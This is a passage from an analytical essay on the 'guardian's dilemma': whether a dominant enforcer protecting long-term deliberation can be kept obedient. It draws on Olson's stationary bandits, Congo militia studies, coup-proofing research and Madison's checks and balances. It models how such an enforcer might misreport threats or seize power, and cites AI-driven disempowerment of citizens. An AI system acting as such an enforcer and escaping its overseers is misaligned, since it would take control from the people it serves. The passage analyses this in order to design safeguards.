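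If the yearly risks stay constant, the length of the deliberation does not affect which side wins unless setting up the enforcer is itself dangerous, for instance because a state tries to conquer its rivals. The original enforcer would be worth a one-off risk of up to 39 per cent over 200 years, but only about 5 per cent over 20 years, so people who expect a short deliberation should be less willing to fight for an enforcer.

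The calculation also counts permanent tyranny and an irreversible mistake as equally bad, which neither Hobbes nor Locke would accept. With the original enforcer, 200 years have just under a one-in-three chance of ending in permanent abuse and about an 8 per cent chance of ending in someone else's irreversible mistake. If Hobbes is right that life under a bad sovereign is still tolerable, the 61 per cent figure understates the case for the enforcer. The verdict would flip only if tyranny were worse than the mistake by at least three-quarters of the difference in value between the mistake and a deliberation that survives.

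Hobbes's case is stronger still if tyrannies end by themselves. Suppose they last fifty years on average before giving way to an honest enforcer, and that tyrants in power still stop others from making irreversible moves and make none themselves. After 200 years, there is an 82 per cent chance that free deliberation is under way, an 8 per cent chance that a tyrant is in power, and a 10 per cent chance that someone has made an irreversible move.

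Those assumptions are generous, because a tyrant who is sure of his values has strong reason to settle other star systems before he loses power. The relevant risk is the risk of abuse multiplied by the share of tyrannies that do permanent harm. If half of tyrannies do permanent harm, the original enforcer has a 74 per cent chance of avoiding it. Even with a 1 per cent yearly risk of tyranny, an enforcer would be worth having if fewer than 45 per cent of tyrannies did permanent harm.

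Kant expected a universal despotism to collapse into anarchy, which would bring back the 0.5 per cent risk with no enforcer to reduce it. Whether or not AI could make a regime permanent, past tyrannies are also a poor guide to how long a worldwide one would last, because no other countries would be left to oppose it. As the Cato Institute essay points out, foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer countries helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe.

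## A ruler who profits from prosperous subjects: Olson

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) turned Hobbes's remark about rulers and their subjects' vigour into a theory of why a ruler unrestrained by conscience or a constitution might still treat people tolerably well. If Olson is right, the fifth premise of the guardian's dilemma is less alarming than it looks, because even a selfish enforcer would usually gain most by protecting people.

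### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. But Feng used his army to suppress bandits, and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why anyone would prefer a thief who stayed to thieves who soon left.

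A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, since anything he leaves will go to the next gang. People who expect this produce little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who can hold a territory and keep other thieves out does better by taking a regular share. His subjects know they will keep the rest, so they plant, build and save, and he ends up with more than he could have plundered. He forbids murder because he would lose the taxes the victims would have paid. He pays for public goods, such as roads, when they raise enough extra tax to cover their cost. Olson calls this stake in the territory's output an "encompassing interest".

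Olson thought government over large populations usually began this way, not with the kind of agreement Hobbes described. In a society of a million people, anyone who tries to establish order does all the work himself but gets about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anyone volunteers. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle. The rancher wants to keep his herd, unlike the dogs Plato worried would attack the sheep.

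### The ruler's best tax rate

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. In a simple example, people would produce 100 without taxes, but only 100(1 − t) at tax rate t, because taxes discourage work. The ruler collects 100t(1 − t), which is zero at tax rates of zero and 100 per cent and highest at 50 per cent. Output is then 50, of which he takes 25.

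Now suppose that a majority of the people, who earn 40 per cent of all income, control the government and pay the taxes to themselves. They receive the tax revenue plus 40 per cent of what is left after tax:

100(1 − t)[t + 0.4(1 − t)]

This is largest when t is one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. The majority taxes less than the bandit because a fall in output reduces its own earnings as well as its tax revenue. If the majority earns a share s of income, its best rate is (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s), which reaches zero when s is one-half. McGuire and Olson call a group with a large enough share a "super-encompassing" interest, and they prove that such a group takes nothing for itself from the rest of society.

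| Who rules | Tax rate | Output | Income of those who rule | Income of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bandit | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Majority earning 40% of income | 17% | 83 | 42 | 42 |
| Majority earning 50% of income | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The ruler's share also determines how much he spends on public goods. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) restates the rule that he spends until the last unit of spending brings in just one unit of tax. A ruler who takes half of output will build a road that costs 10 if it raises output by 25, but not if it raises output by only 15, although society would gain in both cases.

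The bandit's self-interest protects his subjects only up to a point, because he stops raising taxes only when a further rise would reduce his revenue, and he can spend the surplus as he likes. Olson notes that autocrats' appetites for military power, prestige and territory cost society more than their palaces do. An enforcer who was sure of his own values could spend the whole surplus on spreading them.

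The model also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers. Olson did apply his theory to Stalin, arguing that Stalin's system obtained a larger share of output for the ruler's purposes than any other kind of regime had. The theory is harder to fit to Mao, whose Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of the people who produced his revenue.

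### When the ruler may not last

A stationary bandit behaves well only if he expects to stay. Suppose he could seize a mill and sell it for 100, or leave it with its owner and collect 5 a year in tax. If we ignore interest and the effect on other investors, he gains by leaving it alone only if he expects to rule for more than twenty years. A ruler who fears a coup next year will take the mill, repudiate his debts and print money. In the extreme case he becomes a roving bandit again. Olson therefore thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that hereditary succession helped them by giving the king a stake in what happened after his death.

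Even a secure ruler faces the commitment problem that made Weingast's lenders wary. Succession is also uncertain, since anyone strong enough to guarantee it could also remove the ruler. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

Making the ruler more secure is not a complete remedy. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, modelled a self-interested ruler who can spend his revenue on himself or invest it in public goods. If the state is too strong, he sets taxes so high that they stifle the economy. If it is too weak, he invests too little because he expects to collect little in future. Acemoglu found the same pattern whether strength meant the power to tax or the ability to stay in office. He also found a third possibility, the "consensually strong" state, in which citizens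 can easily remove the ruler but let him tax heavily as long as he spends enough on public goods. He thinks rich democracies may fit this description.

An enforcer guarding a long reflection could be too weak in Acemoglu's sense. If it expected to lose its position within a few years, it would have little reason to pay for telescopes or interceptors that would be useful only later.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

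Most states began before anyone kept statistics, which makes Olson's account of their origins hard to test. The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo offers a modern substitute, because the government lost control of large areas there and armed groups taxed villages and sometimes ran courts. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) sent surveyors to 239 villages for *On the Origins of the State*. They used local people's memories to reconstruct the history of each village and of 411 nearby mining sites. His main analysis covers 1995 to 2013.

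He used two rises in world mineral prices that the armed groups had not caused. In 2000, Sony's plans for the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in the console. The price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for safe investments.

Porters carry coltan from the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, which they can't hide at a roadblock. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the ore on its way out and provided security. A miner can easily hide a day's gold, so when the price of gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings and charged miners for permits to work. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, protection and control at the coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and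 doubling the gold price raised a similar index for the villages by 0.33.

These results support Olson's claim that bandits settle where they can collect a regular income. But the process was violent. In 2000 the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas.

The effects on villagers were mixed. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by livestock purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled the village than when no armed group did, and 0.32 higher under members of the Congolese army running illegal rackets. Villagers gained nothing measurable under groups linked to foreign interests, although these groups also taxed and offered protection.

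Bandits may choose villages that are about to become richer, so Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to withdraw, and compared the villages they left with villages where no bandit had ruled. The estimated benefit of militia rule rose to 0.71 standard deviations, and foreign-linked groups still brought no reliable benefit. Tax income alone did not make a bandit good for his subjects. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and the army caring more about the population. But the benefit came mainly from regional militias, which households considered legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

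*On the Ends of the State*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tested what happens when bandits lose their long-term income. It examined a military operation that stopped rebels from taxing villages. The rebels responded by plundering the people they had preferred to tax. They did not do this where the state negotiated with them, but negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy. By the same logic, weakening an abusive enforcer without disarming it could make it more dangerous.

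### Rulers who stay for decades

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, found that economies grew more slowly the longer a ruler had been in office, the opposite of what one might expect if long horizons make rulers behave well. They used annual data on 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. After they allowed for investment, schooling, population growth and trade, each additional year in office went with annual growth 0.13 percentage points lower, or about 2.6 points lower by the twentieth year. The effect was strong in young states and seemed to disappear in countries with a long history of statehood.

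The calculation assumes that growth does not affect how long a ruler survives. If slumps bring rulers down, those who last will tend to have better economies, and the true harm may be larger than the estimate.

Olson's theory can explain part of this result, because it depends on how long a ruler expects to remain in power, not how long he has already ruled. In 2012, Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that an ageing dictator's horizon shrinks until he turns back into a roving bandit. Their published article (2014) emphasised two other causes: dictators lack reliable information because subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news, and holding power changes dictators' personalities. These causes are more troubling for Olson's theory, because they could ruin the judgement of even a ruler who expected to stay forever.

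Jones and Olken (2003) came closer to an experiment by studying leaders who died in office, since the timing of their deaths had little to do with the economy. They found that leaders affect growth, particularly in autocracies, and that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies.

Rulers may also hold back growth deliberately. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued that new technologies and institutions can erode the advantages that keep a ruler in office. The rulers most likely to block such changes are entrenched but still have something to fear, since a ruler with strong competitors would risk losing power by blocking them and a completely secure ruler has no need to. The evidence is a model and historical comparisons, not a statistical estimate. In the early nineteenth century, the rulers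 of Russia and Austria resisted railways and factories that they thought would bring unrest, while Britain's landed elite let industry grow.

The patience that keeps Olson's bandit from seizing the mill can also give him more reason to block development than an impatient ruler would have. Suppose a railway would raise a ruler's revenue from 25 to 30 a year but also raise his yearly chance of overthrow from 2 to 3 per cent. If he values all future years equally, he expects to collect 1,250 in total without the railway and 1,000 with it, so he blocks it. If he values each year's revenue 10 per cent less than that of the year before, the total is about 212 without the railway and 236 with it, so he builds it.

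### Would the ruler value free deliberation?

Free discussion is sometimes worth money to a ruler. Science raises output, and a dictator whose officials are afraid to report a failed harvest will make expensive mistakes. He therefore has reason to tolerate experts and honest reports, though he may still suppress them. The Soviet government largely left its nuclear physicists alone while they built its bomb, but it suppressed genetics for years, which harmed its agriculture.

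A debate about what is ultimately of value offers the ruler much less. In the model, he gets a share of any extra output, but he can't tax the benefit when people come to hold better values. The debate could also threaten his security, as the railway could, because the participants may conclude that he should give up power.

The long reflection also requires people to leave enormous resources untouched while they decide what to do with them. A ruler who takes half of all output would get half of whatever settlers produced around other stars, as long as he could still tax them. That share would give him a reason to launch the probes himself.

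The enforcer's income could instead depend on how well the deliberation goes. But whoever pays it would have to decide what counts as success, and nobody knows yet what conclusion a good deliberation would reach. Paying the enforcer for every year without an irreversible move would reward it for banning anything that might lead to one and for never letting the deliberation end.

Self-governing communities under such a ruler might not fill the gap. Azfar and McGuire prove that a democratic local government would stop taxing and spending if a revenue-maximising autocrat already taxed its residents. In the earlier example, where the bandit takes 50 per cent, each extra unit of tax raised by a local council would cost residents about 2, because they would also produce less. The bandit has already paid for every project that raises output by more than 2 per unit spent, so the council's best remaining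 project would raise output by about 2. Residents would keep only half of that, or about 1, which is less than the tax cost them. The result concerns spending that raises output, but a council with no budget would also struggle to pay for schools, public meetings or independent research.

### When machines produce the income

Olson's ruler limits his taxes because people work less when he takes more. The output of machines he owns doesn't depend on how much he takes. Suppose the machines bring him 900 a year and his subjects still pay him 25, less than 3 per cent of his income. If closing all his subjects' businesses cut his yearly chance of overthrow from 2 to 1.9 per cent, he would expect to collect about 47,400 over his reign instead of 46,250. Without the machines, closing them would cost him his entire income.

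Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about states in general in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They draw on research on rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and need little from their citizens. They argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation", a claim that Goldstein and Salib quote and dispute in *Liberalism Forever*. Kulveit and colleagues think that taxes might keep people from starving, but that people would have less and less say in economic decisions.

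The Congolese mines provide some evidence for this worry. When the gold price rose, bandits who could not tax gold directly built up tax offices in the villages. When the coltan price rose, they could collect their income at the mines, and they dismantled the tax offices and courts they had run in nearby villages, even though they still needed miners to dig the coltan.

Goldstein and Salib, who defend markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, reply that tax revenue from private AI differs from a rentier state's income. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who argues that a rentier state's income must come from outside the domestic economy and need only a few people to collect it. The standard example is a Gulf state that owns its oil. If citizens own the AI systems, the government needs them to keep the systems running and pay the tax. Citizens could refuse to do either,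 much as workers can strike today. And if the state redistributes enough of the revenue, ordinary people will remain the economy's main customers and still influence what it produces.

They admit that much depends on who owns the AI. Politics could look very different with one dominant, government-owned system than with a few competing companies, or with cheap models that almost anyone can own. But they think democracy could survive even if a single company owned all the AI, because voters could elect a government that would tax, regulate or expropriate it. Norway has a large, partly nationalised oil industry, and its government remains responsive to voters.

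Their point about ownership rightly shows that Kulveit and colleagues are too quick to liken AI profits to oil rents. But a strike by a few owners would protect those owners, and everyone else would have to rely on elections. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, so its example suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, without suggesting that a windfall gives a ruler any reason to create or keep them. Expropriation could also backfire, since a government that took over the company and kept it would own the source of its income, as a Gulf state does.

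The reply is weakest against the enforcer in the guardian's dilemma. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes them more like coltan than gold. An enforcer strong enough to stop every other actor could seize them instead of taxing them. The owners could then withhold production only as long as the enforcer needed them, or other people, to run the machines.

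## Keeping an armed enforcer obedient

Unlike Olson's ruler, who answers to nobody, most armies are supposed to answer to a government. They are the best-studied case of an enforcer that has to be both strong and controllable, and they often escape control. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Still, many governments have kept powerful armies obedient for generations. If their methods also worked on a guardian of deliberation, the dilemma's third premise, that an enforcer can turn its strength to other ends, would be much weaker.

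### Professionalism, oversight and punishment

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the problem its usual academic name, the "civil–military problematique", in 1996. As *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes him, civilians need a military "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask" and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

Feaver was responding to Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which distinguished two kinds of civilian control. Under subjective control, one civilian group, such as a party or a social class, fills the army with its own people and values. The army then obeys that group, which gives other civilians little protection. Huntington preferred objective control, in which civilians let officers run purely military matters and officers stay out of politics in return. He thought that officers with their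 own expertise and code of conduct would serve any legitimate government. Critics, including Feaver, objected that this argument is nearly circular. If obedience is part of being a professional officer, a coup shows only that the plotters were not professionals, and nobody can use professionalism to predict who will obey.

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treated officers more like employees. Civilians decide how closely to watch them, and officers decide whether to do what civilians want or to "shirk", for example by dragging their feet, leaking to the press or exaggerating the cost of a plan they dislike. Suppose officers gain 10 by shirking and lose 40 if civilians catch and punish them. They will obey if they think the chance of punishment is above one in four. Civilians can raise that chance by using inspectors and rival sources of advice. They can punish officers by cutting budgets,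 forcing them to retire or dismissing them, as President Truman did with General MacArthur in 1951. Feaver argued that American officers shirked more after the Cold War partly because they expected less punishment.

Oversight of this kind works only while officers accept their punishment. MacArthur went home when Truman dismissed him, but a general who commands the only troops in the capital may refuse to go. Feaver's *Right or Wrong?* (2025) looks back on thirty years of American experience and puts more weight on norms. It stresses the strain that democracy places on officers by giving civilians the right to be wrong. A guardian of deliberation would be under the same strain. After preventing space launches for a century, it would have to stand aside if people decided to launch, even if it was convinced they were making a terrible mistake.

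### A ruler, a general and an enemy

McMahon and Slantchev leave norms out and ask what a purely self-interested general would do. Their model has two players, a ruler and a general, and an enemy that may be a foreign army or a domestic rebellion. The ruler first chooses a general and decides how many arms to give him. Candidates vary in competence and in how privileged their social group is. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards must fight the enemy.

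Payoffs in the model range from 0, meaning death or prison, to 1, meaning personal rule. In the article's example, a loyal general who survives receives 0.25, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.30 whether or not it succeeds. He is 16 times as effective as the ruler with the same quantity of arms, so 0.25 units of arms give him a strength of 4, compared with 1 for the ruler's palace defences. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so his coup would succeed four times in five.

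His two options are worth:

- loyalty: 0.25 × the chance of beating the enemy
- a coup: 0.8 × the chance of beating the enemy − 0.30

| Enemy's strength | General's chance of beating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0 (no enemy) | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

He is loyal when the enemy is strong and rebels when it is weak or absent. A strong enemy makes it less likely that he will live to enjoy either reward, but he pays the full cost of the coup regardless. McMahon and Slantchev call this a "circling the wagons" effect. In general, if the general's strength is s, his benefit from loyalty b and the cost of a coup c, he stays loyal when the enemy's strength is at least

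(s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

With the figures above, that threshold is 3.33.

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a stronger enemy can make an army more loyal, contrary to the usual view that dangerous times make armies dangerous because a frightened ruler has to arm them. If the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is, no coup ever happens, because she gives him only as many arms as she safely can. Against an enemy of strength 1, she would ideally provide 0.19 units of arms, for a 75 per cent chance of victory, but that would provoke a coup, so she provides 0.14 and accepts a 69 per cent chance. Against an enemy of strength 4, she can provide the ideal amount without provoking a coup, but she is less safe because the general wins only half the time.

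### When only the general knows the danger

In the model, coups occur again once the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, which is normal because armies specialise in assessing threats. Suppose the ruler knows only that the enemy's strength is either 1 or 4. If she arms the general for the weak enemy, he stays loyal in either case, but his chance of beating the strong one falls from 50 to 35 per cent. If she arms him fully for the strong enemy and it turns out to be weak, he attacks her. She then has a one-in-five chance of defeating the coup and, without her general, a one-in-five chance of defeating the enemy afterwards, so her chance of surviving both is 4 per cent. With these figures, she should arm him for the strong enemy only if she is about 96 per cent sure that it is strong.

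The general can't easily reassure the ruler. *Appendix C* to the article points out that officers who expect cuts when danger recedes have reason to exaggerate it, so rulers discount even their honest reports. An enforcer guarding a long reflection would have the same motive, because its budget and powers would depend on what it told people. It would also probably know more than anyone else about which groups were close to launching a probe.

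McMahon and Slantchev also dispute the common belief that insecure dictators deliberately appoint incompetent generals. In their model, a general's strength is his competence multiplied by his arms, and the ruler pays only for the arms. She therefore does better to hire the ablest general available and give him fewer arms. She should also choose him from a privileged group, because he then has more to lose. To test the argument, McMahon and Slantchev followed the 27 commanders who served under Saddam Hussein at the end of the Iran–Iraq War. By 1990 or 1991, 19 had kept their posts or been promoted, two had died, two had retired and four had disappeared from the record. The sample is small and covers only one dictator, but even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 per cent of the survivors after peace had made their proven ability less valuable to him and more dangerous.

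Broader evidence is consistent with the claim about enemies but doesn't establish the reason for it. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states. They argue that war removes many of the opportunities plotters need, which would lower the risk even if no officer feared the enemy. A serious threat also doesn't always prevent a coup. Malian soldiers staged one in March 2012, in the middle of a war against Tuareg rebels. McMahon and Slantchev mention this coup because the new rulers inherited that war, but within two weeks the rebels had taken the main towns of the north.

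### Armies that stand aside

In the model, the general can be disloyal only by staging a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a second option, letting a rebellion or popular uprising win. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because of this second option, since a competent army often survives a change of regime intact and so has little motive to save the old ruler.

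McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general whose side loses to the enemy gets nothing. If the strong enemy in the earlier example would instead keep him on, giving him a benefit of 0.15, he does best to stand aside, because fighting loyally is worth 0.125 to him and a coup 0.10. A stronger enemy now makes him less reliable, because it lowers the value of fighting but not the value of standing aside. The original result returns only if the enemy would destroy him along with the ruler. Paine likewise concludes that a competent army will be loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime's elite.

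President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt gave his officers privileges that included profitable businesses, one of which made Jeep Wranglers. *Appendix C* cites this as a sensible way to buy loyalty. But when mass protests broke out in 2011, the generals declined to save him. They kept their businesses, and the head of military intelligence at the time became president three years later.

Paine's second form of disloyalty is a particular danger for deliberation because an enforcer could commit it without wanting to rule. The enforcer might conclude that a group preparing to settle the stars was likely to succeed and would treat it well afterwards.

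### Regimes founded by rebels

Some rulers manage to trust strong armies. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine (2022) studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by victorious rebels seldom broke down and suffered fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. During a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real authority because they win more battles that way. After victory, the rebels replace the old state's army with their own. The leader and his commanders have dealt with one another for years, so they can more easily believe each other's promises to share power. Rebel regimes were also more likely to appoint a minister of defence, usually a senior figure from the rebellion, whereas a more nervous dictator might keep the post for himself.

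*How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) makes the related argument that a dictator with a professional army is safest consulting its commanders. They can credibly promise to support him if he shares power with the officer corps, and credibly threaten to remove him if he doesn't.

The finding about rebel regimes may partly reflect which rebellions win. A movement has to be unusually cohesive to survive a long war, and the same cohesion would prevent coups later with or without a power-sharing deal. The deals can also collapse. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe governed for 37 years with comrades from the war against white rule. In November 2017 he dismissed his vice-president, a veteran of that war, and the army removed Mugabe within weeks.

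Such a deal also does nothing for people outside it. Eritrea's government came to power through a thirty-year rebellion, has kept its leader in office since independence in 1993, and has never held a national election. A guardian and its commanders could trust one another completely and still rule everybody else. The trust also came from a long war that nobody would want to recreate.

### Rival forces

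Rulers who can't rely on shared history often set one armed force against another. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, and it is the most common form of coup-proofing. A presidential guard, militarised police force or party militia stands ready to fight the regular army if the army tries to overthrow the government.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, raising the cost of a coup helps protect both the ruler and the country. If an attempt cost the general 0.40 instead of 0.30, he would stay loyal when facing the weak enemy even with the full 0.19 units of arms, so the ruler could arm him fully without risking a coup.

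The evidence on counterbalancing the regular military with rival forces is less encouraging. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combined annual data on many countries' security forces with sixteen case studies. It found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist and less because the different forces are difficult to coordinate. De Bruin's later book, which draws on data from 110 countries, also describes the drawbacks. In an interview, Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she said that counterbalancing doesn't deter attempts and sometimes provokes them, because regular soldiers resent the favoured force.

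To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose rival forces cut the success rate of coups from 50 to 30 per cent but increase the number of attempts by a third. Successful coups would fall by a fifth, while failed ones would nearly double. Failed coups can be very destructive when both sides have armies. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports De Bruin's finding that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight raises the risk. Her case studies of newly created counterweights include Ghana and Mali, where the army overthrew the government in 1966 and 1968 respectively, and Sierra Leone and Cuba, where the rulers survived.

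Researchers disagree about whether rival forces deter coups. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, lists seven studies, including one by De Bruin, as showing that coup-proofing makes coups less likely. The disagreement may arise partly because some studies count coup attempts and others count only successful coups, and a measure can make attempts fail without making them less frequent. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) compared dictatorships before and after failed coups and found that the dictators moderately built up rival forces afterward. Countries with many rival forces will therefore tend to be ones where soldiers were already rebellious, which makes the forces look less effective at deterring coups than they are.

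Rival forces also seem to shift violence from coups to civil conflict. Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, found that states with more rival forces faced a significantly higher risk of civil conflict. Part of the reason is that a divided army is bad at fighting rebels. But Powell also found that some leaders were indifferent to an insurgency or even benefited from it.

Coup-proofing also appears to make armies worse at fighting foreign enemies. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used a new dataset on wartime relations between governments and armies. They found that states that practised coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after accounting for type of government and material strength. The same was true of states that used their armies heavily for internal security. Talmadge (2015), in *The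 Dictator's Army*, traces the damage to how regimes that fear coups handle promotion, training, command and information. Preventing officers from training with neighbouring units or speaking freely to those units' commanders makes plots harder to organise, but it also leaves the units less able to fight together.

A guardian of deliberation could afford little of this damage, because it has to stop every probe.

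### An enforcer with no enemy left

McMahon and Slantchev wrote about ordinary states, so what their model implies for a worldwide enforcer is an inference. Let the deliberating public and its government take the ruler's place, the enforcer the general's, and the groups that might defect the enemy's. The second premise of the guardian's dilemma requires an enforcer stronger than any likely coalition of those groups, and by the same reasoning it would easily defeat the government's own guards. If its coup is practically certain to succeed, the condition for loyalty becomes

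c ≥ (1 − b) × the chance of beating the enemy

An enforcer at least as strong as its enemy has at least an even chance of winning. If loyalty is worth 0.25, the penalty for a coup must therefore be at least 0.375 to deter it, and the required penalty rises towards 0.75 as the enemy weakens. With the penalty of 0.30 in the earlier example, no enemy weaker than the enforcer would keep it loyal. Fear of a third party restrains the enforcer less as the enforcer becomes dominant, and not at all once no third party is left.

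Even a capable defector may not restrain the enforcer in that way. An enemy disciplines the general only because he would lose everything if it defeated him. A group with a weapon that could destroy civilisation would frighten an enforcer for the same reason, but a group that wanted to send a probe to another star might pose no danger to it.

*Appendix C* notes that a general who was loyal during a war may turn on the ruler once he has won it. The ruler can avoid this by cultivating several enemies or by never quite defeating the one she has. Rulers who tolerate insurgencies, as some of Powell's did, may be doing so for this reason. This would be reckless during a long reflection, because the enemies worth keeping would be groups capable of the irreversible moves the enforcer exists to prevent.

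The end of the Cold War offers a partial test. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, argues that civilian control worsened in the United States and Russia once their rivalry ended, as the model predicts. But he saw little danger of a coup in either country, and the American armed forces did not try to seize power during the years when no other state could match them. Professional norms, comfortable careers and the likelihood that many soldiers and officials would refuse to take part were apparently enough to prevent it. Similar restraints could keep an enforcer without an equal obedient, although the risk of refusal only restrains an enforcer that needs people.

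Rival forces could also keep the enforcer loyal when there is no outside enemy. Suppose the enforcer consists of two equally strong forces under separate commanders. If either attempts a coup and the other resists, the coup has an even chance of success. With the earlier figures, the attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.20, less than the 0.25 from loyalty, so both stay loyal. This assumes that the second commander would fight. If the two agreed to share power, as victorious rebels do, nobody would be left to stop them. If they fought, a group with a probe ready could launch it while they were busy with each other.

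## Dividing power between branches and governments

Two armed commanders keep each other loyal only if each would rather resist the other than share power with him. The classic argument for dividing a government depends on the same condition. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that anyone who holds power tends to push it until he meets a limit, so a free constitution must set one power to check another. A body that both makes and carries out the laws can make tyrannical laws and carry them out tyrannically. Madison agreed, and in *The Federalist 47* (1788) he defined tyranny as one person or group holding legislative, executive and judicial power together, even if the group is large or elected. If such a division held, the fourth premise of the guardian's dilemma would fail, because some part of the enforcer could always stop the rest.

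### Parchment barriers

Madison did not think that putting the division in writing was enough to preserve it. His next essay, *The Federalist 48*, calls such clauses "parchment barriers" and gives two examples of their failure. One is Virginia, whose constitution expressly separated the three powers. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature nevertheless decided disputes that belonged in court and routinely directed the executive. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their posts, so they were in no position to object. Jefferson warned that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one", even if the people had elected them.

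In Pennsylvania, an official council examined in 1783 and 1784 whether each branch had followed the constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. Madison acknowledged that the war explained some of these breaches. He chose both examples to suit his argument, but in each the legislature broke a clear rule.

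In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues more generally that a written precaution is futile if the people it binds gain by breaking it and nobody else gains by enforcing it. He credits the argument first to Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, who was discussing proposed bans on standing armies in peacetime. Hamilton expected a government under such a ban either to insist that the danger had not passed or to ignore the ban. A clause letting a guardian of deliberation act only in emergencies would have the same weakness, especially if the guardian knew more than anyone else about the danger.

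In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving the officials in each branch both the means and the personal motive to resist the other branches. He wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. Because he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, he wanted to split it into two chambers chosen in different ways and strengthen the executive with a veto. Federalism added what he called a "double security", because the people divide power between the states and the national government, and each government then divides its share among branches.

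Madison may have misjudged which branch most needed watching. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* remarks that his fear of the legislature may surprise readers today, who have seen the presidency grow. The founders of a worldwide enforcer would have less experience to go on than he did, and could easily strengthen the wrong part of it.

### Federalism and the power to leave

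Weingast called his federal answer to the commitment problem market-preserving federalism, and gave it five conditions:

1. At least two levels of government rule the same people, each with its own defined area of authority.
2. The division enforces itself, so the central government cannot abolish it at will.
3. The lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
4. Goods, workers and capital can move freely between them.
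5. The lower governments pay for their own mistakes, because they can't print money or borrow without limit.

Under these conditions, a province that confiscates factories loses investors and workers to its neighbours, and its budget suffers. Weingast thought such federalism had played an important part in the economic rise of England and the United States, and was helping China's more recent growth. In 2001 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer compared China with Russia, which had also decentralised but whose local governments often stifled new firms. They attributed much of the difference to the Chinese Communist Party's power to promote and dismiss local officials. If they are right, China is an awkward example of such federalism, because its success depended on a centre strong enough to take back the provinces' freedom.

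Competition of this kind could help a long reflection, because a community that punished unpopular opinions would lose its best thinkers to more tolerant ones. But it would make irreversible moves harder to prevent, since groups that want to launch a probe would settle wherever the rules were weakest. One lax province would be enough, so the ban on launches has to apply everywhere.

### Parties and elected leaders

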